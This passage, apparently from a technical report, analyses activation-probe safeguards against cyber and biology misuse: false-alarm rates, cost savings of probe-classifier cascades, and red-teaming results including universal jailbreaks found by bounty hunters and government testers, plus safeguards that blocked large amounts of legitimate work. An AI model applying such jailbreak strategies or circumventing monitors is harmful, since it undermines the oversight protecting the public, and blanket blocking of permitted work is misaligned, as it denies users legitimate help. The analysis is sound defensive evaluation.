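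The system card has better evidence that false alarms fell. Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic to two earlier models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Opus 5's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, while catching nearly as large a share of harmful examples. The shadow deployment's block rate has no such labels. The language model can misjudge intent, but its labels still allow a comparison on sessions that should not be blocked.

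In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic also reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It kept a wide safety margin because the new model is more capable in cybersecurity, and the classifiers are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

### Biology on Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company says the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

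On 7 August Anthropic announced an update that had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. This figure is unrelated to the 85% forecast for Opus 5's cyber classifiers. If the launch version blocked almost every biology query, roughly 15% would still trigger a fallback after the update. People should now be able to ask about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

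Anthropic reduced false alarms by rewriting the classifier's constitution with advice from outside and internal experts, producing new training data from it, and retraining. Most of the false alarms therefore seem to have come from Anthropic's choice of what to block, rather than from a limit on what a classifier can distinguish. That choice depends partly on the classifier, though, because a company that trusts its classifier's precision can set a narrower safety margin.

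### OpenAI's tenfold increase

OpenAI also chose to start with strict safeguards. It says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those on previous models. It admits that this can get in the way of benign users and promises to keep reducing the impact.

The tenfold increase in blocked activity more likely reflects OpenAI blocking a wider range of dual-use work than a tenfold improvement in catching attackers. If the amount and definition of harmful activity had stayed the same, the increase would mean that the older safeguards had blocked at most a tenth of it. "Potentially harmful" covers a defender's vulnerability research as well as a criminal's, and OpenAI does not say how many of the additional blocks affected legitimate users.

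OpenAI does measure false alarms in the refusals it trains into its models. On a test of harmless but advanced biology questions, GPT-5.5 wrongly refused 8.3%, while Sol wrongly refused 1.1%. These figures don't include blocks by the classifiers, which can still stop a question that the model is willing to answer.

Sol had no answers blocked on Frontier-Bench, which suggests that its classifiers allow at least some difficult technical work. This is weaker evidence about the probes, because Anthropic could observe only whether an answer was blocked. If one of OpenAI's activation classifiers paused an answer and the second check cleared it, the only outward sign would have been a short delay.

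### How much of this comes from the probes

The Opus 5 system card shows that Anthropic now uses in live deployment the two-stage arrangement it had tested in shadow mode, with a probe screening all of the model's traffic for cyber misuse. Anthropic writes that Fable 5's cyber classifier also applies to Opus 5, apart from the exception for source code, which implies that Fable 5 has the same arrangement.

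Anthropic does not give an escalation rate for either model's cyber probe. The rate must be at least as high as the rate of cyber blocks, because the system can block only what the probe escalates. The published figures are not enough to tell whether a mistaken block came from an oversensitive probe, an oversensitive language model or a deliberately wide margin. For biology on Fable 5, Anthropic's August post mentions only "safety classifiers" and does not say whether they include a probe.

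The shadow deployment suggests one way a probe could add false alarms. After the probe escalates an exchange, its score still counts toward the final decision, unlike the score from the first stage of the older cascade. Suppose the system blocks anything above 1, and a harmless question about a pathogen gets 4 from the probe and −1 from the external classifier. The combined score is 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × (−1) = 1.75, so the system blocks a question that the classifier alone would have allowed. Because the probe tends to flag harmless science, this could explain why the final system blocks more than the cascade did. Different thresholds or different traffic could also explain it. Anthropic could test this by scoring the same month of escalated exchanges with the external classifier alone and checking a sample of the cases where the verdict changes.

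## What the cost savings measure

The 5.5% escalation rate on live traffic also largely determines what Anthropic's system costs to run. Published savings from probes range from a factor of 2 or 3 to a factor of a million, mostly because researchers compared different things. The largest figures come from comparing a probe alone with a language model, while the smaller ones come from comparing whole systems, in which a language model still does part of the work and accounts for nearly all of the cost.

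| Reported saving | Source | Cheaper option | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000,000 times | McKenzie and colleagues | Probe alone | A language model with 8 to 12 billion parameters |
| Over 10,000 times | Kramár and colleagues | Probe alone | A Gemini model reading every prompt |
| 100 times | Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Probe and external classifier, offline test | The same classifier on every exchange |
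| About 50 times | Kramár and colleagues | Probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Flash on every prompt |
| About 40 times | Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Finished system | An older exchange classifier on every exchange |
| About 8 times | Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Finished system | The cascade of two external classifiers |
| 2 to 3 times | McKenzie and colleagues | Probe and a language model | The same language model on every conversation |

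### The probe alone

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measure cost in operations, meaning single multiplications or additions. A linear probe needs two per activation, one multiplication and one addition. In their illustration, a probe on all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 activations per layer needs

2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token.

A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a small classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many as the probe.

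The team says the guarded model in this illustration is Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. But McKenzie and colleagues list 62 layers for that model, with 5,376 activations each. With those dimensions, the probe needs about 667,000 operations, and the ratio falls to about 12,000. In both cases, the probe adds roughly 0.001% to the guarded model's 54 billion operations per token.

McKenzie's team arrived at a millionfold saving in computation with a probe that reads only one layer of Llama 3.3 70B. That layer has 8,192 activations, so scoring a token with one weight per activation takes 16,384 operations. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 billion operations per token, nearly a million times as many. A model with 1 billion parameters takes about 120,000 times as many operations as the probe, and a second copy of Llama 3.3 70B takes 8.5 million times as many.

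The team emphasised the comparison with models of 8 to 12 billion parameters because the probes did about as well as those models by AUROC. The probes compare less well at the strict thresholds a safeguard needs. With false positives limited to 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. Even a prompted model with 8 billion parameters caught more than the probe.

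Both teams leave out the computation a language model does to draw on all the earlier tokens when it processes each new one, which grows with the length of the text. McKenzie's team could ignore this because its texts had at most 4,000 tokens. The omitted computation equals all the rest at about 61,000 tokens, by the team's formula for the 8-billion-parameter model. A probe's computation per token stays the same, so probes save even more on very long prompts than these ratios show.

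Google's probe also reads one layer, but it is a small neural network with two layers of 100 units each. If the model's layer had 4,096 activations, the probe's first layer alone would take about 819,000 operations per token, more than twice as many as Anthropic's linear probe needs for all 46 layers. This is still negligible compared with the computation a language model does per token.

### What a cascade costs

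A probe's own cost hardly matters once a developer pairs it with a language model. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first stage escalates a share e of exchanges, the average cost is

C = c₁ + e·c₂

Let the second stage cost 1 unit per exchange. In Anthropic's older cascade, the first stage was a language model about a third as expensive, and it escalated about 10% of traffic:

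C = 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The first stage therefore accounted for about 77% of the total, which is also the share that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. Replacing it with a nearly free probe that escalates 5.5% gives

C ≈ 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

This is about one-eighth of 0.43, again in line with the paper. Most of the saving comes from no longer running a small language model on everything, and the rest from the lower escalation rate. If the probe had also escalated 10%, the system would still have cost about a quarter as much.

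Making the probe cheaper would barely reduce the total cost. If the probe costs 1/21,000 of a unit, making it a hundred times as expensive would raise the total only from 0.055 to about 0.06, whereas doubling the escalation rate would double the total.

The calculation assumes that escalated exchanges are of average length, but they may well be longer, because a long exchange gives the probe more chances to cross its threshold. If they were twice as long, the second stage would cost twice as much per escalated exchange in both systems. The older cascade would cost 0.53 and the newer one 0.11, so the saving would shrink from about 8 times to about 5. The paper doesn't state whether Anthropic measured the eightfold saving or calculated it from the escalation rates, so the close match is not strong evidence that the lengths were equal.

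When the first stage costs almost nothing, the two-stage system cuts the cost of running the second stage on everything by a factor of about 1/e, where e is the escalation rate. Anthropic's offline figure of a 100-fold saving therefore implies an escalation rate of about 1%. The probe escalated 5.5% of live traffic, which gives a saving of about 18-fold.

McKenzie and colleagues found a much smaller saving in their own cascade. Sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters worked as well as sending all of them. This reduced compute by a factor of 2.5, even though the probe used only about a millionth as much compute as the model. But half of the test conversations were high-stakes by design, and the team escalated the cases where the probe was least certain. Misuse is much rarer in ordinary traffic, so a developer can usually let a far larger share through on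 the probe's score alone.

### Where the fortyfold saving came from

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues express the cost of each system relative to the 2025 design, which they set at 100. The last column below multiplies those numbers by the 23.7% overhead that Anthropic estimated for the original system:

| System | Relative cost | Estimated overhead on the guarded model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies (the 2025 design) | 100 | 23.7% |
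| One exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 | 36% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8 | 6.6% |
| Probe, then probe and external classifier together | 3.5 | 0.8% |

The claim of "over 40x" comes from dividing 150 by 3.5, which gives about 43. The baseline is the most expensive system in the table, which cost 50% more than the 2025 design it replaced. Compared with that earlier design, the reduction is about 29x.

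Anthropic had already achieved much of the saving before it added a probe. The older cascade reduced the cost from 150 to 27.8, a factor of 5.4, and the probe reduced it by a further factor of 7.9, to 3.5. In absolute terms, the older cascade accounted for 122 of the 146.5 units saved, or 83%.

Part of that first step did not come from cascades either, because Anthropic had also moved to a newer, more efficient classifier and improved the software that runs it. The paper attributes a threefold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier alone, but the other published numbers suggest a little less. If running the classifier on 5.5% of traffic costs 3.5 units, running it on all traffic would cost about 64 units, a 2.3-fold reduction from 150. The 64-unit estimate also nearly reproduces the older cascade's cost of 27.8 (0.43 × 64 ≈ 27.5), so the threefold figure is probably rounded or measured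 differently.

How much the probe saves depends on what Anthropic would have used without it. Adding the probe directly to the updated classifier would have cut the cost from 64 to 3.5, a factor of 18. But Anthropic already had a cheaper cascade, and the probe cut the cost of that system by only a factor of 8. The factor of 18 is more relevant to a developer that now runs one language-model classifier on everything, provided its probe can work at a similar escalation rate.

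### The overhead on the guarded model

The same ratio between two safeguards' costs can mean a large or small saving relative to the cost of running the model. By the estimates in the table, replacing the older cascade with the probe system lowers the overhead from 6.6% to 0.8%, which saves about 6% of the model's running cost. Another eightfold reduction would save less than 1%.

Anthropic puts the new system's overhead at "roughly 1%" on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The 0.8% estimate is close to that, but the check is rough because the 23.7% figure it uses dates from when Anthropic was guarding an earlier model.

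The overhead depends on the guarded model because it is expressed as a fraction of that model's computation. Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic but published the overhead for Opus 4.0, from its larger and more expensive line of models. If Sonnet 4.5 needed a third of Opus 4.0's computation, the same second-stage classifier would add about 3% instead of 1%. The real figure could also differ if traffic to the two models is escalated at different rates.

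### Google's three operating points

Kramár and colleagues report three figures that are easy to run together. Each comes from a different setting of the thresholds that determine which prompts go to Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Setting | Prompts sent to Flash | Cost relative to Flash on everything | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | None | Under 1/10,000 | Higher error than Flash |
| Low-cost cascade | About 2%, implied by the cost | About 1/50 | Lower error than Flash |
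| Lowest-error cascade | 8% | About 1/12, implied by the share | Lowest error of the three |

The implied figures assume that the prompts sent to Flash are of average length. According to a caption in the paper, Google's probes achieve "better performance than language models at over 10,000× lower cost". This claim combines the cost of the first setting with the accuracy of the other two. To beat Flash, the cascade had to send some prompts to Flash, which raised its cost to around 200 times that of the probe alone. Even then, the error bars overlapped.

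The 8% is also uncertain. An appendix puts the share of queries sent to Flash at about 3% for the same lowest-error setting, which would make that setting about 33 times cheaper than using Flash for everything. One figure may be a share of queries and the other a share weighted by cost, or one may be left over from an earlier draft.

Google's team appears to measure a language model's cost by what Google charges developers to use it through the API. Anthropic and McKenzie's team measure computation instead. A price can include profit and spare capacity, so ratios of 10,000 in one paper and 21,000 in another do not mean that one probe is about twice as efficient as the other.

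Overhead is easier to compare across companies. The monitored model in Google's experiments was also Flash, and the team estimates that monitoring a model with one of comparable capability could double the total cost. If so, the low-cost cascade would add at most about 2% and the 8% setting about 8%. Anthropic's 1% overhead is lower largely because its second stage uses a small model to monitor a much larger one.

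### OpenAI's missing figure

The GPT-5.6 system card does not report how much computation OpenAI's activation classifiers use, either in absolute terms or as a share of running the model. The classifiers probably use little, but judging by the formula, adding them could have increased the computation used by the whole system.

OpenAI kept its older topic classifiers, so any conversations that only the activation classifiers flag add to the safety reasoner's work. If the older classifiers escalate 10% of conversations and the activation classifiers add another 2%, the reasoner reads 12%, and its cost rises by a fifth. The extra cost may be worthwhile if the additional conversations contain real misuse. The card also omits the size of the model that checks paused answers and how often it runs.

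### Costs outside the ratios

All of these ratios cover only the cost of running a classifier that has already been trained. McKenzie and colleagues state this assumption and also assume that the activations are free. In their experiments, training a probe took up to two hours on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, after a larger machine had computed the activations. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter classifier took about two hours on a faster chip. The probe was therefore somewhat cheaper to train, but nowhere near a million times cheaper. The whole project, including failed experiments and the language-model classifiers, used about $7,000 of computing.

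A developer has to repeat some of this work for every model because a probe fits only one model. An external classifier reads text, so a developer can reuse it with a new model and only needs to check that it still works. OpenAI released at least three models with activation classifiers between July and September 2026.

Training a probe on every layer also requires a large amount of data. At two bytes per activation, the 46-layer probe in Anthropic's illustration needs 377 kilobytes per token, or 7.5 gigabytes for a 20,000-token exchange. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found it faster to run the guarded model again during training than to store and reload that much data. Anthropic therefore has to pay to run a large model whenever it trains probes, although it can test many designs on the same activations. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing the activations, which is practical for them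 because they use one layer and need only a small fraction of the space.

Google also used computing power to find a good probe. It trained each design in its main comparison 100 times and tried about 2,500 designs in an automated search. Keeping the best of the 100 runs lowered the error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with a typical run. Training on very long prompts cost 22 times as much and required a custom system for loading data.

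Labeling data can cost more than computing. Google had cybersecurity experts label attacks and harmless security questions, whereas Anthropic could reuse the synthetic exchanges it had already made for its external classifiers.

The papers' credits give some idea of how much engineering was involved. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues name three core contributors to the probe's development and fourteen people who worked on infrastructure for probes and classifiers, with two people in both groups. Google's paper has seven authors and thanks fifteen other people by name for work on adding probes to Gemini. Nobody reports how much time these people spent, and any classifier would have needed some of the work. Anthropic's team also found that bugs in the infrastructure could act as jailbreaks, so a company has to test the complete system as well as the probe.

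Red-teaming adds to the cost. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's finished system, close to a year of full-time work for one person, and the company offered up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours on automated searches for jailbreaks, or about a month on a thousand such chips. Developers would need to test any safeguard against misuse, so only part of this expense is due to probes. But using a new probe for each model makes it riskier to rely on tests of the previous one.

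Most of these costs do not grow with traffic, while the savings do. Suppose, for illustration, that a probe costs a company an extra $5 million in salaries, training and tests for one model. Based on the overhead estimates for Anthropic's systems, the probe would recover that cost compared with the 2025 design once the company had spent about $22 million on running the model. Compared with the older cascade, it would do so after about $86 million of that spending. A company with a heavily used model could probably recover a cost of that size, while a small developer might do better to use a classifier that somebody else has already trained.

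## How the deployed systems held up against red-teaming

Red-teamers change their attacks each time a safeguard blocks them, unlike the fixed sets of old jailbreaks used in offline tests. In Anthropic's bounty programme, they found fewer serious jailbreaks per query in the system with a probe than in any of its predecessors, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. UK government testers broke the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. Nearly all of these red-teamers attacked a whole system, so their results provide little information about the probe itself.

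### Anthropic's bounty programme

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave red-teamers access to a guarded model and asked them to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight of a set of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each question, a language model wrote a rubric listing the key points in answers from a model without safeguards. A language model then graded the answers the red-teamers obtained against the rubric. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's.

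The team calls an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets more than five harmful answers, so six is enough. A universal jailbreak, in the strictest sense the team uses, gets all eight. Red-teamers attacked four systems in turn:

| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million (95% interval) | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies (the 2025 design) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) | 4 |
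| One exchange classifier on all traffic | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) | 1 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) | 0 |
| Probe, then probe and external classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) | 0 |

The counts come from the paper. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, which show the true rates reasonably compatible with each count, assuming that vulnerabilities are found independently and at a constant rate. All four intervals overlap, and the probe system's interval fully contains the cascade's.

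### One vulnerability in 198,000 queries

The probe system's rate is about a quarter of the 2025 design's. But suppose the two were equally hard to break. Red-teamers found 14 vulnerabilities in the two systems together, and 22.2% of the queries went to the probe system, so each vulnerability had a 22.2% chance of turning up there. On average, 3.1 of the 14 would. The chance of one or none is

0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15

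Luck alone would therefore produce a result this favourable to the probe system about one time in seven. Researchers usually want that chance to be below one in 20 before they treat a difference as established. If nobody had found that single vulnerability, the chance would have been about one in 25, and the result would have met this threshold.

The cascade of two external classifiers is a better comparison, because the probe replaced its first stage. For this comparison, the calculation gives 0.51, about the same as a coin toss. A 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates ranges from the probe system being about eighty times harder to break than the cascade to being five times easier.

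There is slightly better evidence that the earlier switch to exchange classifiers helped. The three systems that judge the prompt and reply together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If the true rate had not changed since the 2025 design, a gap that large would have a probability of about 0.045. That is borderline, and nobody planned the comparison before seeing the data. Still, about 70% of the fall in the estimated rate came before Anthropic added a probe.

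Anthropic's main result is that red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the probe system in 198,000 queries. Red-teaming of the 2025 design found four in 695,000. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 on average, with about a one-in-three chance of finding none.

The team also reports that the probe system's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum discovery time of any system. But the shortest of thirteen times will usually be shorter than a single time, even if the systems are equally strong. The mean is a fairer measure, and it was 33 hours for the cascade and 30 for the probe system. Red-teamers reported these times themselves.

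If anything, the intervals in the table are too narrow, because there may have been far fewer independent attempts than queries. The red-teamers sent the probe system 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour, which suggests that scripts sent many of them. Thousands of queries may be variations on one idea, and one talented person may find several vulnerabilities.

### Changes between the rounds

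Before the last two rounds, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, to practise on. It also raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones, and stopped deducting credits for queries.

These changes could have moved the results in either direction. People who have seen the rubrics know what the grading requires, which should make the later systems look weaker. But a smaller reward for attacks that get six or seven answers gives people less reason to submit them, and free access encourages queries that lead nowhere, which lowers the rate. The team tried to filter out people who were not really red-teaming by counting only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time.

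The guarded model changed too. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues doubt that this greatly affected their comparison of the first two systems, because the 2025 research found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. That argument is weaker for the last system, because its probe was specific to the guarded model.

According to a footnote, no one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade without a probe, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore did not mean that the system was free of universal jailbreaks. The team thanks three organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for red-teaming "various versions" of its system, but does not say whether experts made a similar effort against the version with a probe.

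The think tank CNAS (2026) describes the January result as the first time Anthropic's method had produced zero universal jailbreaks, but the cascade had already done so in the bounty programme, over nearly three times as many queries. CNAS also notes that red-teamers still found a narrower jailbreak and that stronger attacks were coming. A month later, UK AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

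### GPT-5.6: automated attacks and government testers

OpenAI's recall figures for GPT-5.6, 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, come from difficult cases that experts had checked. On key prompts from red-teamers attempting six tasks related to novel biological threats, OpenAI reports an early recall of 93.5%. Missing 19% of cyber cases matters much more if an attacker can reuse a jailbreak, so searches for reusable jailbreaks are a more important test.

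OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches of this kind. It tried out the jailbreaks on CyberGym, a benchmark that asks a model to reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source software, often over hundreds of steps. These are the results for the best one:

| Condition | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
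| Jailbreak, original safeguards on | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on after fixes | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, whereas the disguised prompts that Anthropic tested in its January paper cut the model's score on science questions by a third or more. A developer therefore can't count on jailbreaks making the model that much less capable.

The 0% success rate applies only to this jailbreak, which OpenAI had studied and used to improve the safeguards, so its failure is unsurprising. The success rate of the best attack found by a new search against the repaired system would be a better measure, but OpenAI does not report one.

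The UK AI Security Institute did better than the automated search. It tested the safeguards over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in each one, although OpenAI fixed earlier findings between rounds. Some worked for long agentic tasks to find vulnerabilities and write exploits. Testers often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI worked on fixes for the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

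The testers had help that a real attacker would not have, including live feedback from the classifiers. An ordinary user whose answer is cut off has to guess why. It is hard to know how much longer the same team would have needed without this help. But real attackers can take more time than a pre-release test allows, and there may be many more of them than there were testers.

Four private firms also spent over a month looking for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch, but does not say how many jailbreaks there were.

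GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released before it had activation classifiers, gives some idea of what the probes added. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem.

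Testers needed hours to find universal jailbreaks before OpenAI added probes, and often needed only hours afterwards. If the new safeguards had made these jailbreaks dramatically harder to find, testers should have taken noticeably longer. A moderate improvement might have gone unnoticed, because the testers had gained experience with OpenAI's safeguards in the meantime and may not have had the same access both times.

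### Claude Fable 5: days of work for partial success

Claude Fable 5 is the best-tested model with a live probe. Anthropic confirms in its system card that the model has the two-stage arrangement of probe and external classifier. Anthropic's goal was for the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though it did not expect the system to be unbreakable.

The company wrote a set of realistic tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability, creating ransomware or taking over a target system. It chose tasks that somewhat older Claude models could usually complete, so that a failure would normally mean the safeguards had worked. Most testers used these tasks:

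| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Harmful answers to single questions within hours; later, sometimes several steps of malicious work by an agent, but not whole long tasks reliably |
| Gray Swan, public competition | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
| Gray Swan, private competition | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
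| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier attack, about five more on UK AISI's automated technique | One strategy that exploited a Firefox vulnerability; narrow jailbreaks on simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on ransomware | No jailbreaks |
| ALICE | Not given | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no completed tasks |
| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks |

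The institute warns against comparing its partial success here with its universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Its results for Fable 5 were interim, the testing window was short, and its staff had to adapt their methods to long agent tasks. They were still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model.

The 100,000 attempts in the competition run by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in testing AI systems, are weaker evidence than they might seem, because participants had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not go back a step after a block. A real attacker could automate attacks and go back after a block. Anthropic's automated red-teamer could also go back, and it completed some of the tasks.

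The private competition was much too small to show anything on its own. At the public competition's rate of two successes in 100,000 attempts, the private competition's 2,000 attempts would have produced 0.04 successes on average. Even if Fable 5 had been ten times as easy to break, the chance of no successes would have been two-thirds.

Fable 5 differed most clearly from earlier models in tests with an automated red-teamer, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training that could split a task into smaller pieces, as a person might. The red-teamer completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, compared with 5% against Fable 5. But Fable 5 was also a different model with a much wider safety margin. Some of the test tasks were simple and had legitimate uses, so part of the drop reflects what Anthropic chose to block.

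Fable 5's safeguards also did well when nobody tried to disguise the requests. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can exploit flaws in a browser engine, they flagged 407 of 410 runs. But the flag came after 27 turns on average, by which time the model may have done some useful work for an attacker.

### The Amazon bypass and the meaning of "jailbreak"

A bypass by Amazon researchers led the US government to restrict Fable 5. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* calls the bypass a jailbreak. Anthropic calls it a minor one, because it reached only requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. At the end of June, the company said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It also said that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were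 "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gives no figures from those tests.

To reduce arguments of this kind, Anthropic has drafted a scale with five levels, from informational to critical. A jailbreak's level depends on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do gets the lowest level, however well it works. A jailbreak's level can therefore fall as other models become more capable.

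For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" has the same meaning as in the draft scale, this does not rule out jailbreaks at the next level down, "high".

The companies' counts are also hard to compare with one another. Anthropic's bounty programme required answers to at least six of eight questions. The private firms that tested GPT-5.6 looked for attacks that worked on "multiple examples", and OpenAI then checked those attacks on longer tasks. For OpenAI's next model, a jailbreak had to unlock prohibited behaviour and was then graded on how much of the model's ability it preserved.

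### GPT-6 Astra and other later tests

OpenAI reports that old cyber jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them, no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench when used against GPT-6 Astra. Its searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations for them. One part of this work used about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computation by the model under attack. The four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The card's red-teaming section does not include a test of the safeguards by the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had found the most serious problems in GPT-5.6.

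SecureBio tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with their safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. Some of the gain may therefore come from refusing more requests overall rather than from better telling the two kinds apart.

Both models have activation classifiers, so their presence alone cannot explain the difference. Astra had also become much harder to jailbreak. With all classifiers off, it refused 98.2% of the attacks in OpenAI's test of severe biological requests, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap exaggerates the improvement, because the attacks came from programs that had been tuned against earlier models. But half of the attacks came from a program that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so the model had not simply learned to recognise familiar prompts.

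Outside researchers have run larger automated tests, but on a much wider range of harms. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and hundreds of thousands of attempts. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked, and most successes came from programs that adjusted each attempt in response to the last. Misuse probes cover only a few kinds of danger, so many of these requests would have tested the model's own refusals or other safeguards.

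Google's offline adaptive attacks come closer to testing a probe alone, but they do not measure how well Gemini's complete safeguards hold up.

### Why the probe's contribution is hard to measure

A red-teamer's attempt can fail because the model refused, the probe caught it, or a later classifier blocked it. A successful attempt got past every layer, but which layer came closest to stopping it cannot be determined from the published totals. To measure the probe's contribution, equally skilled red-teamers would have to attack two systems that differ only in the probe, under the same rules.

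Successful attacks are so rare that a bounty programme would have to be enormous to tell one good system from another. If a probe halved the cascade's rate of 8.8 high-risk vulnerabilities per million queries, Anthropic would need about 4 million queries against each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance. That is some twenty times as many as it collected for the probe system, or around 36,000 hours of red-teaming per version at the same pace.

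Red-teaming results are also harder to transfer between models when each model has its own probe. Most of the attempts in the Gray Swan competition were against Opus 4.8, which had the same external classifier as Fable 5 but a probe trained on its own activations. Anthropic lists this as a reason for caution. The result transfers fairly well for the external classifier, which works on text, but Fable 5's probe was the only part of the classifier system that the public competition did not test.

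Companies could use data they probably already have to find out which part of a safeguard failed. For every successful jailbreak, Anthropic could report whether the probe failed to escalate the exchange or the combined score was too low. It could also run the external classifier on the exchanges the probe let through. If the classifier catches most of them, the probe is the weak point. OpenAI could do something similar with the classifier labels from its testing with the UK institute.

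Anthropic's replay of old attacks separates the probe's effect from that of the other safeguards. It remains the most direct evidence that a probe adds robustness, although the original attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe.

### Two readings of the results

A supporter of probes could fairly object that the statistical test above is too strict. Anthropic adopted the probe largely to save money, and the system's record in red-teaming was at least as good as before. Specialist firms spent days attacking a later version, which protected Fable 5, and had only narrow successes. Attackers with ordinary skills would presumably do worse and would also risk losing their accounts.

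A sceptic would reply that "at least as good" rests on a count of one vulnerability versus five, and that the same counts are compatible with a system five times easier to break. Government testers broke the safeguards on GPT-5.6, which included probes, in every round. Fable 5 did better, but partly because it blocked a lot of legitimate work, which any classifier with a low enough threshold could do. The most capable attackers, such as intelligence services, will not enter a bounty competition.

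None of the tests shows that a probe makes a live system harder to break than a text classifier in the same position would. But the results give no sign that replacing a text classifier with a probe created an obvious weakness, which matters more to a company that wants to reduce its costs. They also support the modest claim that whole systems with probes can make serious misuse slow and laborious, at least for Fable 5. The evidence for GPT-5.6 is much weaker, because testers with inside information often succeeded within hours.

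Anthropic and OpenAI both expect people to keep finding jailbreaks, and both have teams that respond around the clock. Noticing a jailbreak quickly matters because, if a serious attack takes as many exchanges as the companies expect, a universal jailbreak that lasts a day is far less useful than one that lasts months. Red-teamers report what they find to collect a reward or fulfil a contract, so their tests cannot measure how long a jailbreak would last if its finder kept it secret.

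## How much the probes owe to research on refusal

The published record shows little direct influence of refusal research on the probes that catch misuse, though both concern what happens inside a model when somebody asks for something harmful. Neither Anthropic nor Google cites the main papers on refusal, and neither company's probe uses a mechanism that those papers identified. Both companies draw on older work on reading concepts from activations. OpenAI has published too little about its classifiers for outsiders to say where the design came from.

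### The refusal direction

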